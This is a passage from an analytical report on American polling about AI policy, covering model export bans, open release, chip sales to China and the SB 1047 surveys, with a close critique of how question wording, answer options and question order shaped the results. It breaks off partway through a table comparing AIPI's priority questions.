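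In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed that American cloud providers be required to identify their foreign customers and report suspicious activity (Fortune, 2024). Washington could then have used the information to block Chinese users. AIPI asked directly about restricting access. Dupont and colleagues asked about something closer to the administration's proposal, and 53% of their respondents wanted somebody to start tracking data centres or advanced microchips that could be used to develop advanced AI.

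AIPI's result is hard to apply to the rule that took effect in November 2026, because AIPI asked about neither foreign data centres nor a threshold for computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It says they probably prefer data centres outside the United States because American authorities can gather intelligence more easily at home. A restriction on American cloud companies might miss data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia that those companies do not own. The November rule covers them, but only above a set amount of computing power.

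The evidence on cloud access comes from a single poll question, probably asked in 2024, on which many respondents were undecided. AIPI did not repeat the question in January 2025 or June 2026, and no other published poll on the subject has turned up.

### Publishing powerful models openly

When AIPI asked in the same May poll, "Should we open source powerful AI models?", 15% said yes, 56% said no and 29% didn't know. Supporters of open release argued that it spreads the power and benefits of AI widely instead of leaving them with a few organisations. Opponents argued that bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons or spread propaganda.

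AIPI described open source models as ones "where the code is public, so anyone can use and alter them". This is a simplification, since people need a model's weights as well as its code to run and modify it. AIPI had explained the previous year, in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, that it accepted a small loss of technical precision because most respondents probably would not know what weights were. The description still conveys the most important point here, that anyone can use a published model.

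YouGov conducted that earlier poll for AIPI on September 2–6, 2023, among 1,118 voters, of whom 47% opposed open sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it. Opposition was 9 points higher in the May poll, and support was 8 points lower. Both differences exceed the margin of error of about 6 points for comparing the two polls, but AIPI had changed both the pollster and the sample, so the differences may not reflect a change in opinion.

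AIPI tested another argument for open release in July 2024. In *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), Robertson describes an online poll of nearly 1,000 people that asked about positions held by Donald Trump and his allies. One question was based on the position of JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, who had defended open models on free speech grounds. Respondents chose between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure models that might protect free speech. They preferred to keep advanced AI from China by 43 points. This is a weak test of the free speech argument, because AIPI described the free speech option as less secure. Respondents could not choose open models that were safe to publish, though many supporters of open release believe most open models are.

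### Why an export ban conflicts with open release

A law that kept powerful American models from foreign adversaries would also have to stop the open release of those models' weights. Blocking downloads from Chinese internet addresses would achieve little, because one person elsewhere could download the model and share it.

Someone who wants both an export ban and the open release of powerful models therefore wants two policies that cannot work together. AIPI's toplines don't show how each person answered both questions, but the totals set some limits. 15% supported open release, so at most 15% can have held both views. The 64% who wanted a ban and the 56% who opposed open release add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have given both answers:

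64% + 56% − 100% = 20%.

The overlap can't be larger than 56%, the size of the smaller group, so between a fifth and a little over half of respondents gave answers that amounted to a workable ban on powerful models, including open ones. At least 8% (64 − 56) supported the export ban without opposing open release, and most of them were probably unsure about open release.

AIPI's question about open release is weak evidence of how voters would see a law against it, because "should we" could refer to what companies ought to do voluntarily or to what the government should allow. AIPI also didn't tell respondents that stopping a release would also keep the model from Americans, or that China's developers might release open models in its place. The second point is similar to the Center for Democracy & Technology's argument to the White House.

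AIPI's published questions from January 2025 and June 2026 mention open release only in passing, in the export question, and TechNet's 2025 poll does not mention it. No other poll on it since the start of 2025 has turned up. The available results therefore predate January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model and chatbot that made Chinese AI widely known in the United States.

### Chinese models in the United States, and copies of American ones

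Unlike an export ban, an American ban on Chinese models would keep a foreign technology out. No published poll on whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States has turned up. For Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Morning Consult asked 2,076 registered voters about China's advances in AI on February 13–15, 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's release. Of these voters, 47% said that the advances threatened national security, 30% said that China could overtake the American economy, and 23% were not concerned. The answers show worry about Chinese AI, but Morning Consult did not ask whether the government should ban or limit Chinese models.

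Many respondents probably also had little information on which to base their answers. Morning Consult reported that 82% had heard of ChatGPT or DeepSeek and 40% had heard only of ChatGPT, which implies that about 42% had heard of DeepSeek.

Americans' behaviour suggests less caution about China than their survey answers do. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* contrasts the public's concern for American leadership with the popularity of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's app stores after its January 2025 release. The people who downloaded it may not be the ones who worry about China, and someone can use a free Chinese app and still want American models kept at home. But the downloads suggest that users could resist a ban on Chinese models in a way they would not resist an export ban.

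Americans may also have become less convinced that the United States has a lead to protect. Morning Consult's November 2025 poll for TechNet found that 48% of voters thought the United States was leading in AI, 25% thought China was and 25% were unsure. By July 2026, more than a third of Americans saw China as the leader, according to a Pew survey reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026). The two polls used different samples, so the difference may not be a trend. If belief in China's lead has spread, AIPI's argument that China relies on American technology may be less persuasive than it was in January 2025, when AIPI last used it in the export question.

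No published poll has turned up on whether the government should stop foreign companies from copying American models through distillation. In February 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether President Biden had done enough about "China’s theft of and access to advanced U.S. technology", and 49% said he had not while 30% said he had. But that question was about Biden's record and covered all advanced technology. AIPI's June 2026 question on security requirements is also only indirect evidence. Some respondents may have taken "access to proprietary AI technology" to include copying, but the cybersecurity measures in the question would do little against distillation.

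## How many want sales of AI chips to China restricted?

In three polls between May and November 2026, 58% to 66% of voters wanted the United States to ban or pause sales of AI chips to China, or to police exports of chips and chipmaking equipment more closely. The policies ranged from a ban on every AI chip to a requirement that exporters report suspicious buyers. All three sponsors want tougher rules on chip sales or tougher treatment of Nvidia, the main seller. No poll on chip sales by a chipmaker or trade association has turned up for comparison. On exporting AI products, there was such a poll, by the trade association TechNet, and its results were almost the same as AIPI's.

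People can support export controls and still doubt that they work. In April 2025, Verasight found that 65% of adults thought American export controls on technology were ineffective or counterproductive.

### Sell, ban or split the difference

American Compass (2026) asked the most detailed questions about chips. YouGov interviewed 1,039 people for the think tank on May 1–5, 2026, and kept the 1,000 who best matched the country's registered voters. American Compass describes the results as the views of "Americans", but the survey covered only registered voters. The margin of error is at least 3 points.

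YouGov told respondents that the United States was "far ahead of China" in the advanced chips used for AI, then gave them a case for each side. Supporters of sales argue that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market, giving the United States a strategic advantage. Opponents want the biggest possible lead over China in the number and quality of chips, and argue that China would never let an American company control its market anyway. Respondents had to choose between selling AI chips to China and prohibiting the sale.

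Everyone then read about a compromise, which was to sell China chips "a year or two behind the most advanced ones". Its supporters say that American companies could win business in China while the United States stayed far ahead. Its critics say that China would expand its AI abilities faster and would still have to develop its own chips as quickly as possible. YouGov offered each person two options, which depended on the earlier answer:

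| Answer to the first question | Options on the second question | Where American Compass counted them |
|---|---|---|
| Sell AI chips to China | Sell the most advanced chips | Sell the most advanced (9%) |
| Sell AI chips to China | Sell only less advanced chips | Sell less advanced only (33%) |
| Prohibit the sale | Sell less advanced chips | Sell less advanced only (33%) |
| Prohibit the sale | Prohibit the sale of any AI chips | Prohibit any sale (58%) |

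American Compass led with the 58% who wanted a complete ban on AI chip sales to China. From the same data, it could also have led with the 91% who wanted to keep the best chips from China, or the 42% who would sell China some AI chips.

The 33% who chose older chips include people who had first chosen a ban and people who had first chosen to sell, and American Compass reports only the combined result. A poll that asked only the first question could therefore have found support for a ban anywhere from 58%, if all of them had first chosen to sell, to 91%, if all of them had first chosen a ban.

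The 58% is a fairly demanding measure of support in one respect, because these respondents chose a ban, read an argument for a compromise, and then chose a ban again. However, the second question left little room to change sides. People who first chose to sell could not switch to a full ban, even if the case against selling older chips persuaded them, and people who first chose a ban could not switch to selling the best chips.

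Other parts of the questionnaire probably raised support for the ban. Only the case against sales included a reply to the other side's argument (China would never let an American company control its market). American Compass also left out an important objection to a full ban, that cutting China off gives it a reason to build its own chip industry. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, American controls led Chinese companies and research organisations to invest in substitutes "at an unprecedented pace". The questionnaire used this idea only as a criticism of selling older chips, although it applies at least as strongly to selling none.

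American Compass presents its chip questions after one about the Chinese military. In that question, 70% agreed that the Chinese Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so anything that helps one can also help the other. If YouGov asked the questions in the same order, respondents had the military in mind when they answered the chip questions.

The chip question also had no "not sure" option. In the same survey, 22% chose "not sure" on a question about President Trump's coming trip to Beijing. If 22% were also unsure about chips, and split like everyone else when they had to choose, then offering "not sure" would have lowered support for a full ban from 58% to about 45% (0.78 × 58%). A full ban would still have been the most popular answer, but without a majority. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since undecided people may lean one way when they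 have to choose.

YouGov did not tell respondents what the law was at the time. The government was already licensing sales to China of the H200, which Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* describes as Nvidia's "last-generation" chip. The compromise was close to this policy, so about a third of respondents wanted roughly what the government was doing, 58% wanted something stricter and 9% wanted something looser. Few of the 58% are likely to have known that a full ban would mean withdrawing licences that a Republican administration had granted five months earlier.

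YouGov also asked the 909 respondents who opposed at least some sales which of three arguments they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a full ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime, and that the United States should do everything it can to keep it from China. The argument that China welcomes American companies only to steal their technology was chosen by 18%, and 17% chose the argument that any sale helps China in a race for AI leadership. The remaining 21% said none of these was a good argument.

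The argument about a race resembles the case for a ban that YouGov gave in the first question, but only about one in six supporters of a full ban found it the most convincing. Most of them seem to have had their own reasons before the survey. The fifth who rejected all three arguments might, for example, dislike trade with China in general or have no particular reason.

### A chip ban and a deal with Beijing

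American Compass's respondents wanted to keep chips from China, but when asked about Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping the following week, 66% said that he should "try to get a deal that will increase economic cooperation between our countries". Only 12% wanted a hard line that would further separate the two economies, and 22% were not sure. Most (59%) also thought that 25 years of free trade with China had been good for the United States overall.

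At least 24% of the sample must have wanted both the chip ban and the deal, since 58% and 66% add up to 124%. American Compass used the label "China Hawks" for the 39% who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. Even among them, 55% wanted closer economic cooperation and 24% wanted further separation.

These answers don't have to contradict each other. Someone could want China to buy more American soybeans and aircraft but no AI chips. The question about the summit also had no option for keeping trade at its existing level, so people who were content with that level had to pick closer cooperation, further separation or "not sure". Cooperation probably sounded the most agreeable of the three.

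In practice, the two aims have conflicted. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington's China Hawks* recounts that, for much of the year before November 2026, the Trump administration delayed, dropped or softened measures that might antagonise China. It was trying to repair relations after Beijing had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A president who wants a deal may have to make concessions, and chip controls are an obvious candidate. YouGov did not ask respondents whether they would choose the deal or the ban if they could not have both.

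American Compass favours a complete ban on advanced chip sales and a broader separation of the US and Chinese economies, so the 66% figure was awkward for it. It reported the figure prominently and concluded that Americans are "uncertain about the nature of the threat" and unsure what the alternative to cooperation would be.

### Three bills in one sentence each

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) instead named three chip bills then before Congress, described each in one sentence, and asked whether respondents supported or opposed it. Its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) gives the results from 1,023 likely voters surveyed through web panels on June 18, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.9 points.

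| Bill | What AIPI told respondents it would do | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require exporters of advanced AI chips to add checks and report signs that chips are going to banned countries or users | 60% | 15% | 24% |
| MATCH Act | Require companies in allied nations to follow the rules that stop US companies selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China | 63% | 14% | 23% |
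| AI OVERWATCH Act | Strengthen congressional oversight of exports of advanced AI chips and technologies to "countries of concern" | 66% | 13% | 21% |

AIPI gave no arguments against any of the bills, although it had included opposing arguments in its poll a week earlier. It did not tell respondents that extra checks might raise the price of chips, that allied governments might resent American rules for their companies, or that a vote in Congress might slow down legitimate sales. Respondents also had to rely on names that make the bills sound worth passing, such as the Chip Security Act, which is hard to oppose without knowing more about it.

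The description of the MATCH Act left out the most contentious part of the policy, which is how Washington would impose its rules on Dutch and Japanese equipment makers. AIPI said that foreign companies would have to follow the same rules that US companies "adopted", which makes the rules sound voluntary, but the American government imposed them. A voter could easily agree that everyone should follow the same rules without having any view on how far to press an ally.

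Support for the AI OVERWATCH Act may have little to do with chips. AIPI described it as a bill about who supervises exports, so voters who distrust the president or favor congressional oversight had a reason to support it. The word "oversight" may explain why this bill got slightly more support than the other two.

Of the people who took a side, 80% supported the Chip Security Act, 82% the MATCH Act and 84% the AI OVERWATCH Act. AIPI found similar shares for a ban on exporting models and for limits on sharing "AI software and hardware", where the details of the policy also made little difference to support. The three results are therefore good evidence of general sympathy for such restrictions, but weak evidence of what people think of each bill.

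None of the three bills, as AIPI described them, would ban the sale of a chip that was legal to export at the time, so someone who wanted to sell China older chips could support all three. The results therefore do not confirm American Compass's finding that 58% support a complete ban, even though the numbers are similar.

### A pause on Nvidia's sales

In the most recent poll on chips, 64% of voters wanted to pause Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to buyers in China, according to The New Republic's *Investigating Nvidia Just Shot Way Up on Dems’ Priority List*. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that presses Congress to act against large technology companies, surveyed 1,000 voters online in November 2026 with YouGov Blue, the part of YouGov that serves Democratic and progressive clients.

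An inquiry into whether Nvidia's chips had reached China was more popular than a pause, with 73% in support. The poll also found that 65% thought Nvidia's control of the chip market put the United States at risk. That concern is closer to Demand Progress's usual work on corporate power. Colin McGlynn, its AI policy adviser, told the magazine that some progressives had been slow to take up the issue because they "don't love the China hawk framing".

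The poll's timing probably raised support for restrictions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on November 12, shortly before respondents were asked about the company. The news was full of claims that Nvidia's customers had passed billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Chinese AI companies. Huang had earlier denied that Nvidia had a problem with diverted chips. Nvidia's board reinstated him soon after the interviews ended.

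Even so, 64% is about the same support AIPI found in June for policies on chips, well before the scandal. A pause is also much milder than a permanent ban, so it should have been easier to support. Support may not have risen because most voters who were open to restrictions already favoured them. Naming Nvidia may also have reduced support among people who own its shares or admire the company. A single poll in an unusual week cannot distinguish between these explanations.

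### Why people back controls that they doubt

The main evidence that Americans doubt whether export controls work is Verasight's April 2025 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in *U.S. tech sanctions are not working or counterproductive for two-thirds of Americans* (2025). The survey asked to what extent US sanctions, by restricting American technology, would stop "sanctioned entities from developing their own technology" and relieve national security concerns. Of the respondents, 35% said the sanctions were not effective, 19% called them slightly counterproductive, because they push the sanctioned firms to develop their own technology, and 10% called them completely counterproductive. Another 28% said they were slightly effective, and 8% said very effective.

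The 65% combines people who called the policy not effective, meaning that it achieves nothing, with people who called it counterproductive, meaning that it makes the problem worse. Only 29% chose counterproductive, the answer closest to the argument about Chinese substitutes in the CSIS analysis.

Verasight's answer options were also skewed towards doubt, with three negative choices, two positive ones and no "don't know" option. Someone with no opinion about sanctions may well have chosen "not effective", the most neutral choice. The standard for success was also high, because a control that delayed a Chinese chipmaker by five years would still have failed to stop it.

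Verasight's question also did not mention China or AI chips. Respondents could have been thinking of Russian arms makers or Iranian drones, since the United States restricts technology sales to both countries. The result is some evidence of confidence in technology sanctions, but only indirect evidence of opinion on chip sales to China.

In a separate part of the same survey, 40% of Verasight's respondents approved of restrictions on China's access to technology such as AI. Verasight gives each part of such a survey to different respondents, so nobody can check how many people both approved of the restrictions and thought they failed. If the two sets of respondents had the same opinions, the share holding both views could be as low as about 4% (39.7% + 64.6% − 100%).

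The tension is greater with American Compass's result. If opinions did not change between April 2025 and May 2026, and registered voters think like other adults, at least 23% of people (58% + 65% − 100%) would want to ban all AI chip sales to China while believing that technology controls don't work. People could reasonably hold both views for several reasons.

A voter might support restricting chip sales to slow China down without expecting to stop it. American chips could give China's AI companies a large advantage for the next few years, even if Chinese factories eventually made good replacements, and the voter might think a few years' delay is worthwhile.

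Other people may oppose the sales because they don't want their own country to be the supplier, even if China could buy the chips elsewhere. Many would refuse to sell weapons to a hostile government for the same reason. The most popular argument for a full ban in American Compass's survey was that the United States should do everything it can to deny China a dangerous technology. This is similarly a reason to try, whether or not a ban would succeed.

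Doubt about the existing controls can also be a reason to tighten them. If chips reach China through smugglers and intermediaries, a voter can conclude that the rules are too weak, and so call them "not effective" while still supporting restrictions. AIPI's description of the Chip Security Act appeals to this worry, since the bill would make exporters look for diverted chips.

Voters who support the controls to slow China down should lose interest in them if China catches up quickly, while those who object to the US being China's supplier should not. No pollster appears to have asked the same people whether they support chip controls, whether they expect them to work, and why.

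### What restrictions would cost American companies

Lost business is the main harm that American companies attribute to export controls. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated American Export Licensing Regime Eroding Competitiveness With China* says that around 40% of companies report negative effects from the controls, including lost sales, broken relationships with customers and a reputation in China as unreliable suppliers. The council represents American companies that do business in China, so it has an interest in publicizing these losses. The 40% figure covers all export controls, not just those on AI chips, and reflects companies' experiences rather than public opinion.

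Pollsters have asked the public about this cost only in general terms. In its June 18 poll, AIPI asked which goal should have a higher priority for advanced AI chips and technology. Of respondents, 64% chose "restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security", 25% chose helping American companies sell more technology and compete in global markets, and 11% were not sure.

This question treated business interests more fairly than the questions on the three bills did, because respondents could choose them as a goal in their own right. The share siding with companies was also larger than in AIPI's poll a week earlier, when 16% opposed limits on sharing AI software and hardware after reading that the limits could hurt American companies abroad. Some voters seem to care about exports but will not oppose a security measure outright.

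However, the words "when needed" made the security option easy to choose. A voter who thinks restrictions are hardly ever necessary could still choose it. AIPI's press release summarised the choice as one between restricting sales when national security requires it and having them "maximized for exports". Respondents had read a more attractive description of the business side, and the release makes it less clear that a quarter of them preferred to help American companies compete.

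American Compass did not ask about lost business either. Its argument for selling chips mentioned leading the Chinese market, but not the revenue, jobs or research budgets that might depend on it. No known published poll gives voters an estimate of what a chip ban would cost American companies and then asks whether they still want it.

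## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

Between July and September 2024, three polls of Californians found 59%, 28% and 62% support for the same AI bill. The 28% came from a question that gave respondents only reasons to oppose the bill. Adding an opposing argument to a more balanced description changed support much less. When AIPI did this in January 2025, support for cybersecurity rules fell from 68% to 64%.

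Researchers measure the effect of wording with a split ballot, in which they randomly divide a sample, give each half a different version of a question, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than sampling error can be attributed to the wording. The AI Policy Institute says it ran split-sample experiments on several topics in June 2026, but its toplines do not include separate results for each random group. Most comparisons between AI polls therefore involve differences in respondents, dates or preceding questions as well as wording.

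### Three descriptions of one California bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047 to make AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them with cybersecurity measures. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

AIPI, which supported SB 1047, surveyed 1,000 Californians on July 9 and published the questions in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce then commissioned a poll from Bold Decision, which interviewed 1,005 likely voters on August 9–12. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the California Chamber among the bill's opponents. AIPI ran another poll, with the sceptic Dean Ball, on September 13–14.

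| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision for the Chamber, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests, and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions | Create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" | Require safety protocols, audits and certified compliance, and create a state board |
| Who would have to comply | Companies that develop advanced AI | "Small startup companies" | Developers of large AI models |
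| Penalty | Liability for catastrophic harm | Possible fines of "tens of millions of dollars" | Civil lawsuits by the attorney general |
| Case for | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against | Red tape, lost innovation, companies leaving, harm to small and open source developers | Companies leaving and taking jobs with them | Power concentrated in a few companies, harm to open source AI |
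| Left out | The $100 million threshold, cybersecurity duties | The bill's purpose, the threshold, cybersecurity duties | The exact threshold, cybersecurity duties |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

Bold Decision told respondents about a regulator, fines and "orders from state bureaucrats", but didn't mention safety or explain what the bill was for. The only argument it gave them was that "burdensome regulations" would push companies, investment and jobs out of California.

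The preceding question strengthened that argument. In Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), respondents had just read that AI could bring $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs to the state within five years, and four in five had then said it was important for California to lead the industry. A bill that might drive jobs away would have looked worse after that than at the start of the survey.

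Rosenblatt, a partner at Bold Decision, also wrote that likely voters "express great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs. None of the five questions in his memo asked whether they had that concern. Respondents opposed the bill after reading a question that included the claim about innovation and jobs.

For The American Prospect, journalist Garrison Lovely collected reactions to the poll. Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called the question "really badly biased" and was surprised that opposition was only 46%. Speaking for the Chamber, Denise Davis replied that the wording came directly from the bill and highlighted the financial penalties developers could face.

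The Chamber had a point about the agency, since in August the bill still provided for a new state office to oversee compliance. Wiener removed that office a few days after the interviews. But a small start-up does not spend $100 million on training a model. Lovely also noted that the attorney general could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and the developer had also ignored its own safety plan or fallen short of industry best practice. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes part of the wider dispute over SB 1047 to potential misrepresentations of its text.

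Wiener's term "push poll" isn't quite right. In a push poll, campaign callers pose as pollsters to spread a damaging claim to as many voters as possible, with little interest in the answers. Bold Decision interviewed a normal sample and reported the answers. The Chamber first promoted the poll without the full results but published them later the same day, which let critics check the question.

Stanley Payne described the effect of a one-sided question in *The Art of Asking Questions* (1951). When interviewers asked whether most manufacturers could avoid layoffs in slack periods, 63% said they could and 22% said they could not. Other respondents heard the same question with "or do you think layoffs are unavoidable?" added. Only 35% of them said companies could avoid layoffs, and 41% said layoffs were unavoidable. Many people had apparently not thought of the other side until the interviewer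 mentioned it. Bold Decision's respondents had the same difficulty if they did not already know why anyone wanted SB 1047.

### What critics can say against AIPI's version

AIPI's July question gave both sides. The strategist who criticised the Chamber's poll called it "a much fairer question", but added that people could still argue about which arguments AIPI should have used. One objection is that biological weapons are more alarming than red tape. Another is that the question described opponents as accusing the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound less reasonable.

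Some of AIPI's polling choices worked against the bill. Respondents read that it might hit small developers hardest, but not that it covered only models costing more than $100 million. They also saw the opponents' arguments just before answering.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) worded its questionnaire more carefully than its publicity. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* describes support as "even higher" among Democrats, at 71%, and independents, at 51%, but support among independents was lower than the 59% among all respondents.

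The poll that Ball, a sceptic, helped write is the best evidence that AIPI's July wording did not create the majority. Support was 62%, compared with 59% in July. The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is √(5.2² + 3.5²) ≈ 6.3 points, so the results are statistically indistinguishable. The question may still have helped the bill by giving its official title, which begins with "Safe and Secure Innovation", and by putting the supporters' arguments last.

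Respondents became less favourable to the bill as the same survey went on. AIPI next gave them different objections: that the bill could concentrate power in the industry, that laws should focus on present harms, and that the national government should handle long-term risks. This time 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When AIPI then named prominent people and organisations on each side along with their arguments, the split was 48% to 33%.

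The names seem to have mattered mostly to Democrats. Their agreement with the bill's supporters fell from 61% to 50% when AIPI added the names, while Republicans' agreement hardly changed (46% and 47%). Two of the named opponents, Nancy Pelosi and London Breed (then mayor of San Francisco), are prominent Democrats. AIPI also changed the arguments between the two questions, so the names may not account for the whole drop.

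AIPI's headline said that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it (62% to 25%). The last question would have given a ratio of about 1.5. AIPI reported all three results, but its headline used only the most favourable one.

Industry's allies make the same complaint about other polls. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank sceptical of heavy regulation, attacked a survey by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats. ITIF said Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and buried the finding that Americans were almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism about AI. It also objected to loaded phrases, such as an economy "already rigged for the elite".

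Even careful wording may not satisfy respondents who already have a view. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which had publicly warned against overriding state AI laws, tried to word its survey questions as neutrally as possible, but several respondents complained in comments that the survey was biased in favour of the AI industry.

### The part of the bill about cybersecurity

None of the three main questions on SB 1047 mentioned its cybersecurity duties. AIPI asked about them separately in July, in a list of the bill's provisions with no arguments on either side. It found that 73% of respondents supported a provision to "mandate cybersecurity protections, testing, safety protocols, and risk management for high-risk AI models", and 9% opposed it. Because the provision combined several measures, the 73% may include people who wanted testing but had no view on cybersecurity.

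On August 4–5, AIPI surveyed another 1,000 California voters and reported 83% support for mandatory cybersecurity protections. Agreement with the supporters' arguments also rose, from 57% in July to 70%, although the arguments were apparently much the same. The margin of error for comparing the two polls is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either change.

Publicity about the bill may have won people over in those four weeks, but support for the bill itself rose only 6 points, from 59% to 65%, which is within the margin of error. AIPI may also have recruited somewhat different people, since it described the July sample as "California respondents" and the August one as voters. Two polls by the same sponsor, less than a month apart, can evidently differ by 10 points or more for reasons that have little to do with wording.

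### Polls that leave out "not sure"

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of the classic split-ballot experiments in the 1970s and published them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, interviewers asked whether Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America, and about 15% of respondents volunteered that they didn't know. When interviewers offered another group "no opinion" as an answer, about 38% chose it. Without that option, some people who would have chosen it gave an opinion instead.

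AIPI's July poll on SB 1047 shows how leaving out a "not sure" option can inflate a result. The poll asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and 60% answered "just right". But when the same respondents were asked whether their state representatives should vote for the bill, only 47% said yes and 38% were not sure. Many of those who called the bill just right probably chose the middle answer for lack of a better one.

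The same problem may explain a large gap between two polls by supporters of the bill. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, reports that 80% of 1,136 registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. In AIPI's July poll of Californians, only 52% wanted him to sign, while 14% wanted a veto and 34% were not sure.

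Excluding people who were not sure, AIPI's result would be 52 ÷ (52 + 14) ≈ 79%, almost exactly YouGov's figure. This suggests YouGov may not have offered a "not sure" option, but the press release doesn't include the question or the answer choices. The polls were also taken two months apart and covered different populations.

AIPI's May survey, probably from 2024, has an even starker example. When asked whether AI progress should go faster or slower, 83% of respondents chose slower. Earlier in the survey, 50% had agreed that it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure.

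Excluding people who were not sure raises the 50% to only about 60%, well short of 83%. The rest of the gap probably comes from other differences between the two questions. Stopping AI is a more drastic step than slowing it down, and people who were content with the pace of progress could not say so when the only choices were faster and slower.

### Adding the case against cybersecurity rules

AIPI's January 2025 poll comes closest to a controlled comparison on security requirements, because the same 1,228 people answered two consecutive questions about the same policy. Only the second question included the case against it. Support was 4 points lower on that question, and opposition rose from 9% to 15%.

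The usual formula for comparing two polls does not apply when the same people answer twice. What matters is how many of them changed their answer. A margin of error of 3.5 points makes the poll about as precise as a random sample of 784 people. For a sample of that size, a net drop of 4 points would be within chance only if the share who had moved into or out of the supporting group were at least

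784 × (0.04 ÷ 1.96)² + 0.04² ≈ 33%.

The drop in support between the two neighbouring questions is probably real. For chance to explain it, a third of respondents would have had to move into or out of support, which seems unlikely. But AIPI rounds its results, so the real drop could be close to 3 points, and then about 18% would have been enough. The rise in opposition is clear. For chance to explain it, more than half of respondents would have had to move into or out of opposition, and at most 24% (9% + 15%) could have done so.

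AIPI changed the form of the answer as well as the balance of arguments. Instead of supporting or opposing a policy, respondents sided with one of two groups. This matters because some people agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them.

Schuman and Presser showed that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. If the two groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

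Some of the 68% who supported cybersecurity standards may have been agreeing out of habit. When AIPI offered a choice between two sides, there was no single proposal to say yes to, so these people could have answered differently even if the opposing argument did not persuade them.

Other AIPI questions are more exposed to people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. In June 2026, AIPI asked likely voters whether they agreed with three statements about controlling powerful AI, and 82% to 86% agreed with each. In the same survey, no proposal presented with arguments on both sides got more than 71%. All three statements favoured control, so someone who agreed with everything would have looked like a firm supporter of it. One statement also combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it.

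Respondents do not agree with every statement, though. In the May survey, only 24% agreed that it did not matter to them whether AI had generated what they were reading or watching, and 66% disagreed. A habit of agreeing may add some points to an 86% result, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

### Why the order of questions matters

Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley conducted the best-known experiment on question order in 1948. They asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters from other countries come in and report the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% agreed, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should let American reporters in. After asking for fair treatment for American reporters, many people felt obliged to offer the same to Communist reporters.

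A similar wish to be consistent may have affected AIPI's January comparison, because people who had just supported mandatory cybersecurity standards would have had to contradict themselves to side with the opponents. If so, the 4-point drop understates the effect of the opposing case, and support might have been lower among people who read the objections before giving an opinion.

AIPI's second question may also have drawn attention to the conflict and made people more critical than they would otherwise have been. AIPI could have settled this by randomly assigning each half of the sample one of the two questions, or by reversing the order for half. The January poll shows only how people respond to a short argument against a position they have already taken.

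Earlier questions may also have affected both answers. Just before the pair, AIPI asked respondents whether they prioritised keeping powerful AI models from "America's enemies", so they already had enemies in mind when they read about theft by foreign adversaries.

### Four versions of one priority

AIPI has asked that question about priorities in four versions. In each, respondents chose between keeping AI away from hostile people or countries and either spreading its benefits or encouraging innovation.

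| AIPI poll | Option to keep AI away | Other option | What AIPI had just asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 3, probably 2024 | Keep "dangerous models" from "bad actors" | Provide the benefits of AI to everyone | Chinese cloud access, exports to adversaries, open release | 66% to 19% |
| January 2025 | Keep powerful AI models from "America's enemies" | Give developers freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public | Excitement or concern about AI | 52% to 27% |
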